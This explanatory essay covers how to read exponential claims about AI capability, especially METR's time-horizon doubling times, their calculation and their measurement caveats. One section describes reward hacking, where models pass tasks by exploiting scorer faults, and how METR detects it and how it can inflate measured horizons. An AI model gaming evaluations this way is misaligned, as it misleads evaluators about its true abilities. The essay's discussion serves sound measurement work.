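# How to Interpret Exponential Trend Claims About AI Capability

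## What exponential growth means in mathematics and in everyday speech

People often describe the capability of artificial intelligence (AI) as growing exponentially, and forecasters extend that growth to predict what AI systems will do and when. The best-known claim comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, which found that the length of the software tasks the best models can complete doubles every few months. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR put the doubling time at 196 days for 2019 to 2025, 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for models released since 2024.

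In METR's claim, the quantity that doubles is the time horizon of frontier models, which are models that rank among the most capable when they are released. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which METR predicts the model will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure. It describes how hard a task is, but people often mistake it for the time a model spends working. AI agents typically finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than humans do, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

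METR's claim is therefore about a time horizon, measured in minutes or hours. This makes it more precise than "AI is improving exponentially", because only a quantity can grow exponentially, and "AI" is not a quantity. Whether doubling the time horizon doubles capability is a separate question, and the rest of this section discusses only how the time horizon grows.

### Constant percentage growth

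A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. If x₀ is the amount at the start and x(t) the amount after a time t, one can write this in three equivalent ways:

x(t) = x₀ · (1 + g)^t = x₀ · e^(rt) = x₀ · 2^(t/T)

In the first form, g is the growth rate, meaning the increase per unit of time as a share of the current amount; for growth of 10% a year, g = 0.10. The second form uses the constant e, about 2.718, and a continuous growth rate r. In the third, T is the doubling time. Two formulas connect them:

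r = ln(1 + g) and T = ln 2 / r

Here ln is the natural logarithm, the power to which one must raise e to get a given number, and ln 2 is about 0.693. The quantity has doubled when e^(rT) = 2, and solving this equation for T gives the formula. The starting amount x₀ cancels out, so an exponentially growing time horizon takes as long to go from one minute to two as from eight hours to sixteen.

Growth at a constant percentage rate is exponential, whether it compounds once a year or continuously. Suppose a bank adds 10% to an account at the end of every year. A deposit of $1,000 becomes $1,100, then $1,210, then $1,331, and these year-end balances lie exactly on the curve with r = ln 1.1, or about 0.0953. If another bank compounds continuously at a rate of 10%, r = 0.1 and the account gains about 10.5% over a year. The first account doubles in 7.3 years and the second in 6.9. *Intuition and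 exponential growth* (Schonger and Sele, 2021) defines exponential growth using the first of the three forms above, the starting value multiplied by (1 + growth rate)^t. Schonger and Sele add that most real growth of this kind eventually meets a limit, so a logistic curve, which starts almost exponentially and then levels off, may describe it better over the long run.

### Converting a doubling time

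Published claims about AI usually give a doubling time, but readers tend to think in growth per year. A quantity that doubles every seven months, METR's rounded figure for 2019 to 2025, is multiplied by 2^(1/7), or about 1.104, each month, which is growth of 10.4%. Over a year it is multiplied by 2^(12/7), or about 3.28. That is growth of 228%, not 328%, because growth counts only what is added to the starting value.

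Conversions between growth rates and doubling times are wrong if they ignore compounding. Multiplying 10.4% a month by twelve gives 125% a year instead of 228%. Dividing 100% by seven gives 14.3% a month, but a quantity growing at that rate would multiply by about 2.5 in seven months, not double. The rule of 70, which divides 70 by the percentage growth rate to get the doubling time, works well for a savings account but is inaccurate at the much faster rates people report for AI. For growth of 228% a year, it gives a doubling time of 0.31 years, or under four months, instead of seven.

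A quantity with a doubling time of 3.6 months grows by 21% each month and by a factor of 2^(12/3.6), almost exactly ten, each year. On METR's original set of tasks, models released since 2024 showed this doubling time (109 days). A quantity that grows by a factor F over a time s has a doubling time of T = s · ln 2 / ln F, so "tenfold a year" means a doubling every 3.6 months. Halving the doubling time squares the yearly factor, so even modest-looking differences between doubling times matter a lot.

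| Doubling time | Growth per month | Factor per year | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 10.4% | 3.3 | 228% |
| 196 days (6.4 months) | 11.4% | 3.6 | 264% |
| 131 days (4.3 months) | 17.5% | 6.9 | 591% |
| 3.6 months | 21.2% | 10.1 | 908% |
| 89 days (2.9 months) | 26.8% | 17.2 | about 1,620% |

The first two rows describe what METR treats as the same trend. METR rounds 196 days to "7 months", although 196 days is closer to six and a half. The rounding hardly matters over one year, but over five years a seven-month doubling time multiplies the quantity by about 380, and a 196-day doubling time by about 640.

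The question "faster by how much?" also has more than one correct answer. In January 2026 METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228, and its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR described this as 20% faster progress, which is close to the drop in doubling time of about 21%. But the continuous growth rate r, which is inversely proportional to the doubling time, rose by 26%, and the growth factor per year rose by about 50%, from 4.6 to 6.9. A comparison of two trends should use the same measure throughout.

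### How everyday usage departs from the definition

In everyday speech, "exponential" mostly means "very fast", but the mathematical term doesn't imply speed. Savings that earn 2% a year grow exponentially, yet take 35 years to double. If one person puts $1,000 in an account at that rate, and another puts $1,000 in a drawer and adds $50 a week, the money in the drawer grows linearly but exceeds the account balance for more than 340 years. Exponential growth eventually overtakes any linear growth, but that can take a long time, and someone who means that progress is fast can say so. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "rapidly" in its title, which describes speed without specifying the shape of the curve.

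News reports add their own confusion. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) explains METR's exponential trend as "a doubling in growth" and reports that AI is getting twice as good roughly every seven months. In METR's trend, the time horizon doubles. The amount it gains in each period doubles too, so "a doubling in growth" is partly right, but most readers will take "growth" to mean the growth rate, which stays the same. If the growth rate itself doubled every seven months, the time horizon would increase far faster than METR has reported. "Twice as good" also replaces the time horizon with a judgement about quality.

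People also often call any upward curve exponential. The distance a stone has fallen curves upward when plotted against time, but its growth is quadratic. The distance increases with the square of the time, so its percentage growth rate falls from one second to the next.

The phrase "10% a year" can make linear growth sound exponential. If a $1,000 investment pays 10% of the original sum every year, it gains $100 each year and reaches $2,000 after ten years, which is linear growth. If it grew by 10% of its current value each year, it would reach $2,594. In the linear case, the annual growth rate falls from 10% in the first year to 5.3% in the tenth, because $100 is a shrinking share of the total.

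Differences between percentages, such as benchmark scores, are measured in percentage points. If a model scores 50% and its predecessor scored 40%, the score has risen by 10 percentage points, or 25%. The claim that scores "rise 10% a year" could therefore describe linear growth (40%, 50%, 60%) or exponential growth (40%, 44%, 48.4%). The exponential growth cannot last long, because scores cannot exceed 100%. Counting wrong answers instead of right ones can also make the same improvement look much larger. When a score rises from 90% to 95%, it gains 5 percentage points, or 5.6%, but the share of wrong answers halves.

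### The equal-ratios test

Dividing each number in a series by the one before it shows whether growth is exponential, provided the numbers were measured at equal intervals. If the ratios are equal, the growth is exponential. If they shrink, it is slower than exponential, however steep the curve looks. If they rise, it is super-exponential, which means the doubling time is getting shorter. In the table below, every series starts at 100 and reaches 196 two periods later.

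| Type of growth | Series | Ratio of each number to the previous one |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 100, 148, 196, 244, 292, 340 | 1.48, 1.32, 1.24, 1.20, 1.16 |
| Quadratic | 100, 144, 196, 256, 324, 400 | 1.44, 1.36, 1.31, 1.27, 1.23 |
| Exponential | 100, 140, 196, 274, 384, 538 | 1.40, 1.40, 1.40, 1.40, 1.40 |
| Super-exponential | 100, 135, 196, 303, 501, 876 | 1.35, 1.45, 1.55, 1.65, 1.75 |

The first three numbers in the quadratic and exponential series are nearly identical, with second numbers of 144 and 140 respectively. With a little measurement error, nobody could tell the two series apart. By the sixth number, the quadratic series has reached 400 and the exponential series 538. A short run of data can therefore fit several kinds of growth that later diverge widely.

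Linear growth is x(t) = x₀ + ct, which adds the same amount c in every period. Quadratic growth is x(t) = a + bt + ct², with c above zero. The amount it adds rises by the same step each period, as with 44, 52, 60, 68 and 76 in the table. Its doublings take longer and longer. The quadratic series in the table takes about 2.1 periods to go from 100 to 200, 2.9 more to reach 400, and 4.1 more to reach 800.

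Super-exponential growth has no single formula. One version is x(t) = x₀ · e^(at + bt²), with b above zero, where the growth rate climbs steadily but the quantity stays finite at every date. Another is hyperbolic growth, x(t) = C / (t* − t), where the quantity doubles each time the remaining time until the date t* halves. If t* is eight years away, the next doubling takes four years, the one after that two, then one. The formula goes to infinity as t approaches t*. No physical quantity can do that, so even a hyperbolic curve that fits past data must fail before t*.

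### Logarithmic scales

On an ordinary axis equal distances stand for equal differences, and the step from one hour to two is as long as the step from eight hours to nine. On a logarithmic scale equal distances stand for equal ratios, so the step from one hour to two is as long as the step from eight hours to sixteen. Taking logarithms of the exponential formula shows what this does to the curve:

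ln x(t) = ln x₀ + rt

That is the equation of a straight line with slope r, so exponential growth appears straight on a logarithmic scale, and a steeper line means a shorter doubling time. Linear growth, which is straight on an ordinary axis, bends downward on a logarithmic one, as does the quadratic series in the table. Super-exponential growth bends upward. The main reason to use a logarithmic chart is that it lets readers check for equal ratios by eye.

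A logarithmic axis compresses large differences. METR publishes a confidence interval with each time horizon, a range of values compatible with the data if the assumed statistical model is right. For an early version of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, the estimate is 3.5 minutes, with an interval of 1.6 to 6.9 minutes. For Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, the estimate is 320 minutes, with an interval of 170 to 729 minutes. In both cases the upper end is about 4.3 times the lower end, so the two error bars are about the same length on a logarithmic axis, even though the first covers about five minutes and the second more than nine hours. Reading the values off the axis therefore gives a better idea of what the newest model can do in practice than looking at the length of its bar. A logarithmic axis also has no zero, so it can't show a model that completes no tasks.

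An exponential curve has no "knee" where growth turns from slow to fast, though commentators often say AI has just reached one. The curve does appear to bend upward on an ordinary axis, but the date of the bend depends on the range plotted. Moving forward by a time s gives x(t + s) = e^(rs) · x(t), which is the same curve with every height multiplied by a constant. If we move the chart's time window forward by s and rescale the vertical axis by that constant, the curve looks the same, but the bend falls at a later date.

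On a linear axis, the point where an exponential curve seems to bend upward depends on where the chart ends. If the vertical axis runs from zero to the latest value, the most recent doubling fills the top half of the chart, and everything more than three doublings old lies in the bottom eighth. With a doubling time of seven months, the curve therefore seems to start rising steeply about 21 months before the end of the chart. That is early 2022 on a chart that ends in December 2023, and early 2025 on a chart of the same trend that ends in December 2026. A bend on a logarithmic axis, however, means that the growth rate has changed.

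### Two meanings of "accelerating"

The word "accelerating" causes similar trouble. It can mean that the amount gained in each period is getting larger, which is true of all exponential growth. A time horizon that starts at one hour and doubles every seven months gains one hour in the first seven months, two in the next seven and four in the seven after that. "Accelerating" can also mean that the doubling time is getting shorter, which makes the growth super-exponential. METR's doubling times of 196, 131 and 89 days for successively later starting dates suggest this second kind of acceleration.

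Doubling time can lengthen while the absolute gain per month rises. Suppose a time horizon goes from four hours to eight in four months, then from eight to sixteen in seven months. The doubling time has lengthened by three quarters, but the monthly gain has risen from one hour to 1.14 hours. A report could accurately describe progress as slowing down based on the doubling time, or as speeding up based on the hours gained per month.

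*Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, uses "accelerated" in both senses. Epoch AI examined four measures of capability and found strong evidence that three accelerated around the same time, apparently due to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. One of the three is the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon. Steady exponential growth is a straight line on that measure, so acceleration means a shorter doubling time. Another is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. Epoch AI did not take the logarithm of the index, so acceleration means more points gained per year.

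### How people misjudge compounding

Exponential claims are hard to judge partly because the word is used loosely, and partly because most people are bad at continuing an exponential in their heads, even when they know that it is one. Psychologists call this second difficulty exponential growth bias, which Stango and Zinman, quoted in *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*, define as "the pervasive tendency to linearize exponential functions when assessing them intuitively."

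In the classic experiment, reported in *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), Wagenaar and Sagaria showed people the beginning of a series that followed y = e^(bx), as numbers or as a graph, and asked them to extend it by intuition. According to Teichman and Zamir (2022), 90% of the participants in one such test gave estimates below half the correct answer, and two-thirds gave estimates below a tenth of it.

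Wagenaar and Timmers (1978), in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, describe the earlier answers with a simple model in which people apply a constant growth factor that is much too small, as though they had taken in less than a fifth of the exponent. If b = 1, the series begins 3, 7, 20, 55, 148, multiplying by 2.72 at every step, and five steps later it has passed 22,000. A person who takes in a fifth of the exponent multiplies by 1.22 at every step and arrives at about 400. As the title indicates, more data points did not improve the answers.

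*Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (1977) reported that participants misjudged exponential series considerably less when the series decreased instead of increasing, whether it was shown as numbers or as a graph. When the decreasing series was shown as numbers, about a quarter of the participants matched the statistical norm.

The strength of the 1975 experiment as evidence is open to question. Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, treats it as flawed research that scientists cited more and more during the COVID-19 pandemic, though he concedes in the title that the conclusion was right. The case for the bias no longer depends on that experiment. In *Misunderstanding Savings Growth* (2011), most participants expected savings to grow linearly over 40 years, and so grossly underestimated what they would have at retirement. The pandemic then prompted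 new studies of the bias, this time involving a process that people were following in the news.

*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online studies of Americans from the second half of March 2020. In the first, participants guessed the total number of coronavirus cases for each of the past five days. Their average guesses formed nearly a straight line, too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and they underestimated the growth by 45.7%. The answers also depended partly on how closely people had followed the news, so they are not a pure test of reasoning about growth.

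Their third study comes closer to one. All participants read the current number of infections, learned that it doubled every three days, and estimated the number 15 days ahead. The correct calculation is five doublings, a factor of 32. In the control condition, people answered at once. In the other condition, they first wrote down estimates for four intermediate dates, three days apart, and their final estimates were 173% higher, or 2.7 times as high.

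How a growth rate is expressed also affects how well people understand it. In an online experiment on 25 and 26 March 2020, Schonger and Sele described the same epidemic to students in Zurich from outside science, technology, engineering and mathematics, giving 116 of them its growth rate and 111 its doubling time. The correct answer was about 13,000 cases. The median answer was 5,000 in the growth-rate group, where 65% underestimated, and 15,000 in the doubling-time group, where 41% did. METR's practice of reporting doubling times is therefore the better choice for a typical reader, and a yearly percentage such as 228% probably conveys less than its precision suggests.

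Knowing about the bias gives little protection against it. In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, participants considered an outbreak of 974 cases that grows by either 26% or 9% a day for 30 days. The higher rate leads to about a million cases and the lower one to about 13,000. Participants who saw daily growth rates drastically underestimated how many cases the lower rate would prevent. Yet 83% of them expected other people to guess too low for the faster outbreak, as did 91% of those who saw doubling times.

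Logarithmic charts help some people predict growth. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, 122 volunteers saw 20 days of a simulated epidemic and estimated the number of cases on day 30. Their underestimates were largest on linear scales, and some estimates on logarithmic scales were close to the correct number. However, the simulated growth rates fell throughout, from 100% a day at the start to between 22% and 29% at the end, so the curves were not strictly exponential and bent downward on a logarithmic scale.

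That design relates to a doubt about the whole literature, which is that people who give low estimates may be expecting growth to slow down rather than getting the arithmetic wrong. Most growth that people encounter does slow down eventually. An experiment that supplies a growth formula and counts every lower answer as an error cannot always distinguish between these explanations. The distinction matters in disagreements about AI. If the time horizon doubles every seven months for three more years, it grows by a factor of about 35, so someone who calculates a factor of ten from those doublings has made a mistake. But someone who accepts the 35 and doubts that the doublings will continue is making a claim about the world that only evidence can settle.

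## How a doubling time is calculated from test results

METR calculates a doubling time in three stages. It times human experts on a set of tasks, estimates each AI model's time horizon from its successes and failures on those tasks, and fits a straight line to the logarithms of the time horizons. All three stages involve choices, and some can change the doubling time by a factor of two.

### Timing people on the tasks

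*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) used 170 automatically scored tasks from three collections. HCAST supplied 97 tasks, mostly in software, that take people between one minute and 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven machine learning problems that take eight hours each. METR wrote the other 66, which take between one and 30 seconds, so that the set could also measure models from before 2023. One of the shortest tasks is to identify which of four files is a shell script. A 56-minute task is to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, and to write a program that does it. An eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

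METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. They generally get the same instructions as the AI models, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. About four people typically attempt each task, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026).

METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts as the length of the task. The geometric mean of three numbers is the cube root of their product. If three people finish a task in 20, 60 and 180 minutes, the geometric mean is 60 minutes, while the ordinary average is 87, so one slow worker has less influence on the result. The geometric mean also suits the later stages of the calculation, which use the logarithm of task length, because it is the ordinary average on a logarithmic scale.

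Failed human attempts don't affect the length METR assigns to a task, and only 286 of the 558 attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench tasks succeeded. METR uses an expert's estimate when it has no usable timings, for example because too few people succeeded. According to Nguyen and Fithian, this applies to 29% of the tasks in version 1.1 of the test, which METR introduced in January 2026.

### From runs to a time horizon

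Each model attempts each task several times, because the same model can succeed on one run and fail on the next. Kwa and colleagues used eight runs per task, and METR later used six. Each run counts as a success or a failure, so when a task has a range of possible scores, METR sets a pass mark based on human performance. On RE-Bench tasks, for example, the pass mark is the average score people reached in seven to nine hours.

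METR then uses logistic regression, a standard method for estimating how the chance of success depends on some other quantity, in this case the length of the task:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · log₂(t)

Here t is the length of the task and p is the chance that the model completes it. The left-hand side is the natural logarithm of the odds of success, where odds of 4 mean four successes for every failure. A larger α means a higher chance of success at every length, and a larger β means the chance falls faster as tasks get longer. The regression finds the α and β that best fit each model's successes and failures. It gives less weight to tasks from large families of similar tasks, so a family of nine counts as three tasks.

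The 50% time horizon is the length at which the odds are 1. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so α = β · log₂(t), and therefore:

50% horizon = 2^(α/β)

At an 80% success rate the odds are 4, which gives:

80% horizon = 2^((α − ln 4)/β)

Suppose that α = 6 and β = 0.75, with t in minutes. The 50% horizon is 2^8, or 256 minutes. The 80% horizon is 2^((6 − ln 4)/0.75), which is about 2^6.15, or about 71 minutes. On this curve, the model has a 95% chance of success at a 16-minute task and an 18% chance at a 17-hour one. Each doubling of task length multiplies the model's odds of success by e^(−0.75), or about 0.47.

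The ratio between the two horizons depends only on β, and in the example it is 3.6. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β between about 0.54 and 0.69. If β were the same for every model, the two horizons would have the same doubling time. In practice the doubling times are very close, at 207 days for the 50% horizon and 204 days for the 80% horizon.

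The formula gives a horizon for any success rate, but the data don't support all of them. In the example, the 99% horizon is under four minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because checking them would require many very short tasks with almost no faults. A single broken task can pull the measured success rate below 99%.

A model with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length can succeed consistently on some of them and fail consistently on others. GPT-5 has a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. When METR looked at its results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the model had succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Task length is therefore only a rough guide to which tasks a model can do.

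### Task length is not working time

The formula doesn't include the time an AI spends on a task, so an agent that completes a task in 20 minutes gets the same credit as one that needs three hours, if the task takes a person four hours. If a company reports that its agent ran unattended for 30 hours, we can't infer anything about the agent's time horizon unless we know how long a person would have needed for the same task.

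A long task, in METR's sense, is one that people cannot easily split up, such as debugging a complex system where each repair reveals a new fault. METR counts 1,000 maths problems that take an hour each as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. The title of Faisal (2026), *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, is easy to misread on this point. Most people's working week consists of many separate tasks, whereas a 50% horizon of one week would mean that the model fails about half the time at single tasks that take a person a week.

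### From horizons to a doubling time

The last stage of the calculation brings in each model's release date, which plays no part in estimating its horizon. METR fits a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons:

log₂(h) = a + b · d

Here h is the time horizon, d is the release date, and b is the number of doublings per unit of time. The doubling time is 1/b.

Suppose four models come out at months 0, 6, 12 and 18, with horizons of 8, 16, 64 and 128 minutes. The base-2 logarithms of these horizons are 3, 4, 6 and 7. The line that fits them with the smallest total squared error rises by 0.233 a month, so the doubling time is about 4.3 months. Comparing only the first and last models gives four doublings in 18 months, or 4.5 months each.

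METR fits its line only to models that set a record for the longest horizon when they came out. In the example, if a company also released a small, cheap model in month 18 with a horizon of 16 minutes, including it would lower the slope to 0.142 and raise the doubling time to 7.0 months. Leaving it out is right for a claim about frontier models, because the best available model is as good as before.

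Using only record-setting models can also exaggerate progress, because luck affects every measured horizon and a lucky model is more likely to set a record. If the measurements become noisier over time, luck will inflate recent records more than early ones and make the doubling time look too short. METR doesn't test every release, so it can miss a record. As of its May 2026 update, METR had not published a horizon for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5.

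To calculate a confidence interval, Kwa and colleagues repeated the analysis 10,000 times. Each time, they drew a new random sample of task families, then of tasks within those families, then of runs on those tasks, with repeats allowed. The spread of the 10,000 estimates shows how much the result depends on which tasks were in the set. For the doubling time of 207 days, the 95% interval was 166 to 240 days.

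Kwa and colleagues are more confident in that slope than in the horizon of any single model. Tasks of the same length vary widely in how hard they are for AI, so a set with too many easy ones makes every model's horizon too long. If every horizon is too long by the same factor, the whole line moves up on a logarithmic scale, but its slope stays the same. The choice of people who are timed on the tasks can have a similar effect. On a small set of METR's own software issues, contractors took five to 18 times as long as the people who maintain the code. Horizons based on maintainers' times would be much shorter, but they would double at the same rate if contractors were slower by the same factor on tasks of every length.

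### The start date

METR's published estimates differ mainly in when the trend starts and which tasks the models attempted. A dash in the table means METR gave no interval.

| Task set | Release dates of models | Doubling time | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 170 tasks | 2019 to early 2025 | 207 days | 166 to 240 days |
| Original, 170 tasks | 2019 to late 2025 | 196 days | 162 to 223 days |
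| Original, 170 tasks | 2023 to late 2025 | 165 days | 129 to 211 days |
| Original, 170 tasks | 2024 to late 2025 | 109 days | – |
| Version 1.1, 228 tasks | 2019 to late 2025 | 196 days | – |
| Version 1.1, 228 tasks | 2023 to late 2025 | 131 days | 107 to 161 days |
| Version 1.1, 228 tasks | 2024 to late 2025 | 89 days | – |

On both task sets, a later start date gives a shorter doubling time, because a line through the whole period averages slower early growth with faster recent growth. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in February 2019, had a horizon of about two seconds. GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes in March 2023, and Claude Opus 4.5 had one of 320 minutes in November 2025. The horizon doubled 6.7 times between GPT-2 and GPT-4, or about once every 220 days, and 6.5 times between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, or once every 151 days.

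A later start also leaves fewer models to fit. Kwa and colleagues had low confidence in their trend for 2024 and 2025, which they fitted to seven frontier models. A start date chosen after seeing the data deserves extra suspicion, since some stretch of any noisy series will look unusually fast. In this case, though, there was an early sign of faster growth, as OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, lay further above the long-run line than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006).

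The extreme case is a doubling time based on two successive records. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12 hours, which is a doubling every two months. But *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the newer model. If we take the older model's five hours as exact, the low end means almost no growth, and the high end means a doubling every three weeks.

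The early part of the trend also has weaknesses. The horizons of the oldest models depend heavily on METR's very short tasks, and success rates jump where those tasks end and the longer HCAST tasks begin. OpenAI had also withdrawn GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so Kwa and colleagues tested the closest available substitutes and plotted them at the original models' release dates.

### The mix of tasks

Changing the tasks can change the doubling time even if the models stay the same. For version 1.1, METR added 73 tasks to its original set, removed 15 and updated 53. The doubling time since 2023 fell because older models did worse on the new set and newer models did better. The horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%.

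Lower horizons at the start and higher ones at the end make the line steeper. On the original tasks, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 5.4 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5 had one of 289 minutes, which gives a doubling time of 172 days. On the new tasks, the doubling time between the same two models is 151 days. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, since it had no rigid rule for selecting them.

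The new estimate of 131 days only just falls within the old estimate's interval of 129 to 211 days. That interval shows how far the estimate might move with an entirely new set of tasks. The two sets share most of their tasks, so we should expect the estimates to be closer than the interval allows, and falling within it is only weak evidence that they agree.

For the whole period since 2019, both versions give a doubling time of 196 days, but the two results aren't independent. METR did not test GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new tasks and reused their old horizons, so the first three points are the same in both versions. Points at the ends of a line have the most influence on its slope.

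### Errors in the human times

An error in the human times affects the doubling time only if it is larger for tasks of some lengths than for others. Kwa and colleagues found such a case when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. The doubling time was about 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. The benchmark's task lengths were estimates of how long an engineer who already knows the code would take, and Kwa and colleagues found them especially low for the easiest tasks. For example, if the best model's true horizon rises from 10 minutes to 80 in 18 months, it doubles three times, or once every six months. But if the estimated lengths of the easy tasks are half what they should be, the first horizon appears to be five minutes, and the same progress looks like four doublings, or one every four and a half months.

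METR's own long tasks raise a similar concern. Version 1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them, and the lengths of the other 26 are estimates. If errors in those estimates had doubled Claude Opus 4.5's measured horizon, the true growth since GPT-4 would be 5.5 doublings instead of 6.5, and the doubling time would be 179 days instead of 151. If the estimates were too low, the true doubling time would be shorter than 151 days.

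*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much these errors could matter. METR treats the length of each task as exact. ErnestScribbler allowed for uncertainty in the lengths, including those based on only a few attempts or on estimates, and recalculated the trend in several ways. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons themselves were more sensitive. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, presumably because people who fail at a task would often have needed longer than those who succeed. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

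These results support METR's greater confidence in the slope, but ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did, the recorded lengths of those tasks are too short, so recent models' estimated horizons are also too short and the true doubling time is shorter than METR's estimate.

### Cheating and changes to the test software

A model can sometimes pass a task without doing it, for example by exploiting a fault in the scorer. Researchers call this reward hacking. METR searches for it with language models, keywords and manual checks. Several people review suspicious runs before METR decides how to score them. METR also changed or removed some tasks in version 1.1 because they were easy to cheat on.

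Undetected cheating could make a model's measured horizon much longer. The model in the earlier example has a horizon of 256 minutes. If cheating raised its success rate on tasks of that length from 50% to 60%, and raised its odds of success by the same factor at every other length, its measured horizon would be about 372 minutes. That increase is a little over half a doubling, or about 70 days of progress at the rate since 2023. Cheating affects the trend if it becomes more or less common from one generation of models to the next. Counting every run that involves cheating as a failure could understate the model's ability, since it might have been able to complete some of those tasks honestly.

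The software that gives a model its tools also affects its score. In 2026 METR moved from Vivaria, its own software, to Inspect, developed by the UK AI Security Institute. On the same tasks, GPT-4o's horizon was 9.2 minutes with Vivaria and 6.0 with Inspect, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 122 minutes with Vivaria and 164 with Inspect. Much of the difference could be chance, although GPT-4o and o3 did score significantly higher with Vivaria. METR concluded that the switch explained only a small part of the change between versions.

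Mistakes in the analysis can also change the result. On 3 March 2026, METR corrected an error in its regularisation, a penalty that stops a fitted curve from following the data too closely. Such penalties usually flatten the curve, which means a smaller β. The effect is largest for strong models, because they fail at few tasks and their 50% horizon may lie beyond most of the data. If a model succeeds at 80% of four-hour tasks, for example, its 50% horizon is 14.4 hours when β is 0.75 and 19.8 hours when β is 0.6. METR published the doubling times of 131 and 89 days in January, before the correction.

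### The longest tasks

By early 2026, the best models were close to the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. Version 1.1 included 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take more than eight hours. Cotra reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the model fails. Because Claude Opus 4.6 failed so few, the top of its interval was more than 12 times the bottom. That range spans 3.6 doublings, or about 16 months of growth at the trend since 2023.

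When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. A doubling time that depends on such measurements is equally unreliable. If the newest point on a chart could be wrong by a factor of three, it cannot show whether the trend has recently sped up or slowed down.

METR's next update, which Kinniment and colleagues published on 20 November 2026, used new tasks. Some would take people far longer than any in the original set, and others are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The exponential trend continued. Faisal, citing The Information, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon of frontier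 models doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, which lies between January's estimates of 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The new estimate shows that rapid growth continued beyond the range that version 1.1 could measure reliably. It doesn't show that progress slowed from 89 days to 110, because both the tasks and the models have changed. The human times remain a weak point, since the lengths of the new long tasks are again partly estimates.

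Comparing the new figure of 3.6 months with earlier ones also requires getting the earlier ones right. Newsroom America and Faisal both write that the original chart showed task length doubling every four months. But METR's original headline figure was about seven months, and four months is close to its later estimate for models released since 2023. The pace seems barely changed if 3.6 months is compared with four, but nearly doubled if it is compared with seven. Either comparison is sound only if the start dates and the tasks match.

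## Whether each doubling is the same amount of progress

Measuring progress in doublings counts an increase in time horizon from three minutes to six as equal to an increase from eight hours to sixteen. Whether they are equal progress depends on what kind of scale the time horizon is and what someone wants it to measure.

### Interval and ratio scales

In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales of measurement by the comparisons they support. An ordinal scale gives only an order, such as finishing places in a race, where the gap between first and second may be a tenth of a second or a minute. An interval scale also has equal units, so differences on it can be compared. A ratio scale has equal units and a true zero, which means none of the quantity, so it is the only kind of scale on which "twice as much" is meaningful.

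Celsius is an interval scale. Warming from 10°C to 20°C is the same increase as warming from 20°C to 30°C, and the steps are still equal in Fahrenheit, where the three temperatures are 50, 68 and 86. But 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. The ratio between those two temperatures is 2 in Celsius and 1.36 in Fahrenheit because the scales have their zeros at different temperatures. Ratios are meaningful on the Kelvin scale because it starts at absolute zero. The two temperatures are 283 and 293 kelvins, so 20°C is about 3.5% hotter than 10°C.

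Different claims about AI capability require different kinds of scale. Saying that one model is more capable than another requires only a scale that puts them in order. Saying that capability rose more this year than last year also requires equal units, and saying that one model is twice as capable as another, or giving a doubling time for capability, requires a true zero as well. For example, the series 100, 200, 400, 800 is exponential because every ratio is 2. If we move the zero so that every number rises by 100, the series becomes 200, 300, 500, 900, and the same growth looks super-exponential because the ratios are now 1.5, 1.67 and 1.8.

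### Three axes for the same models

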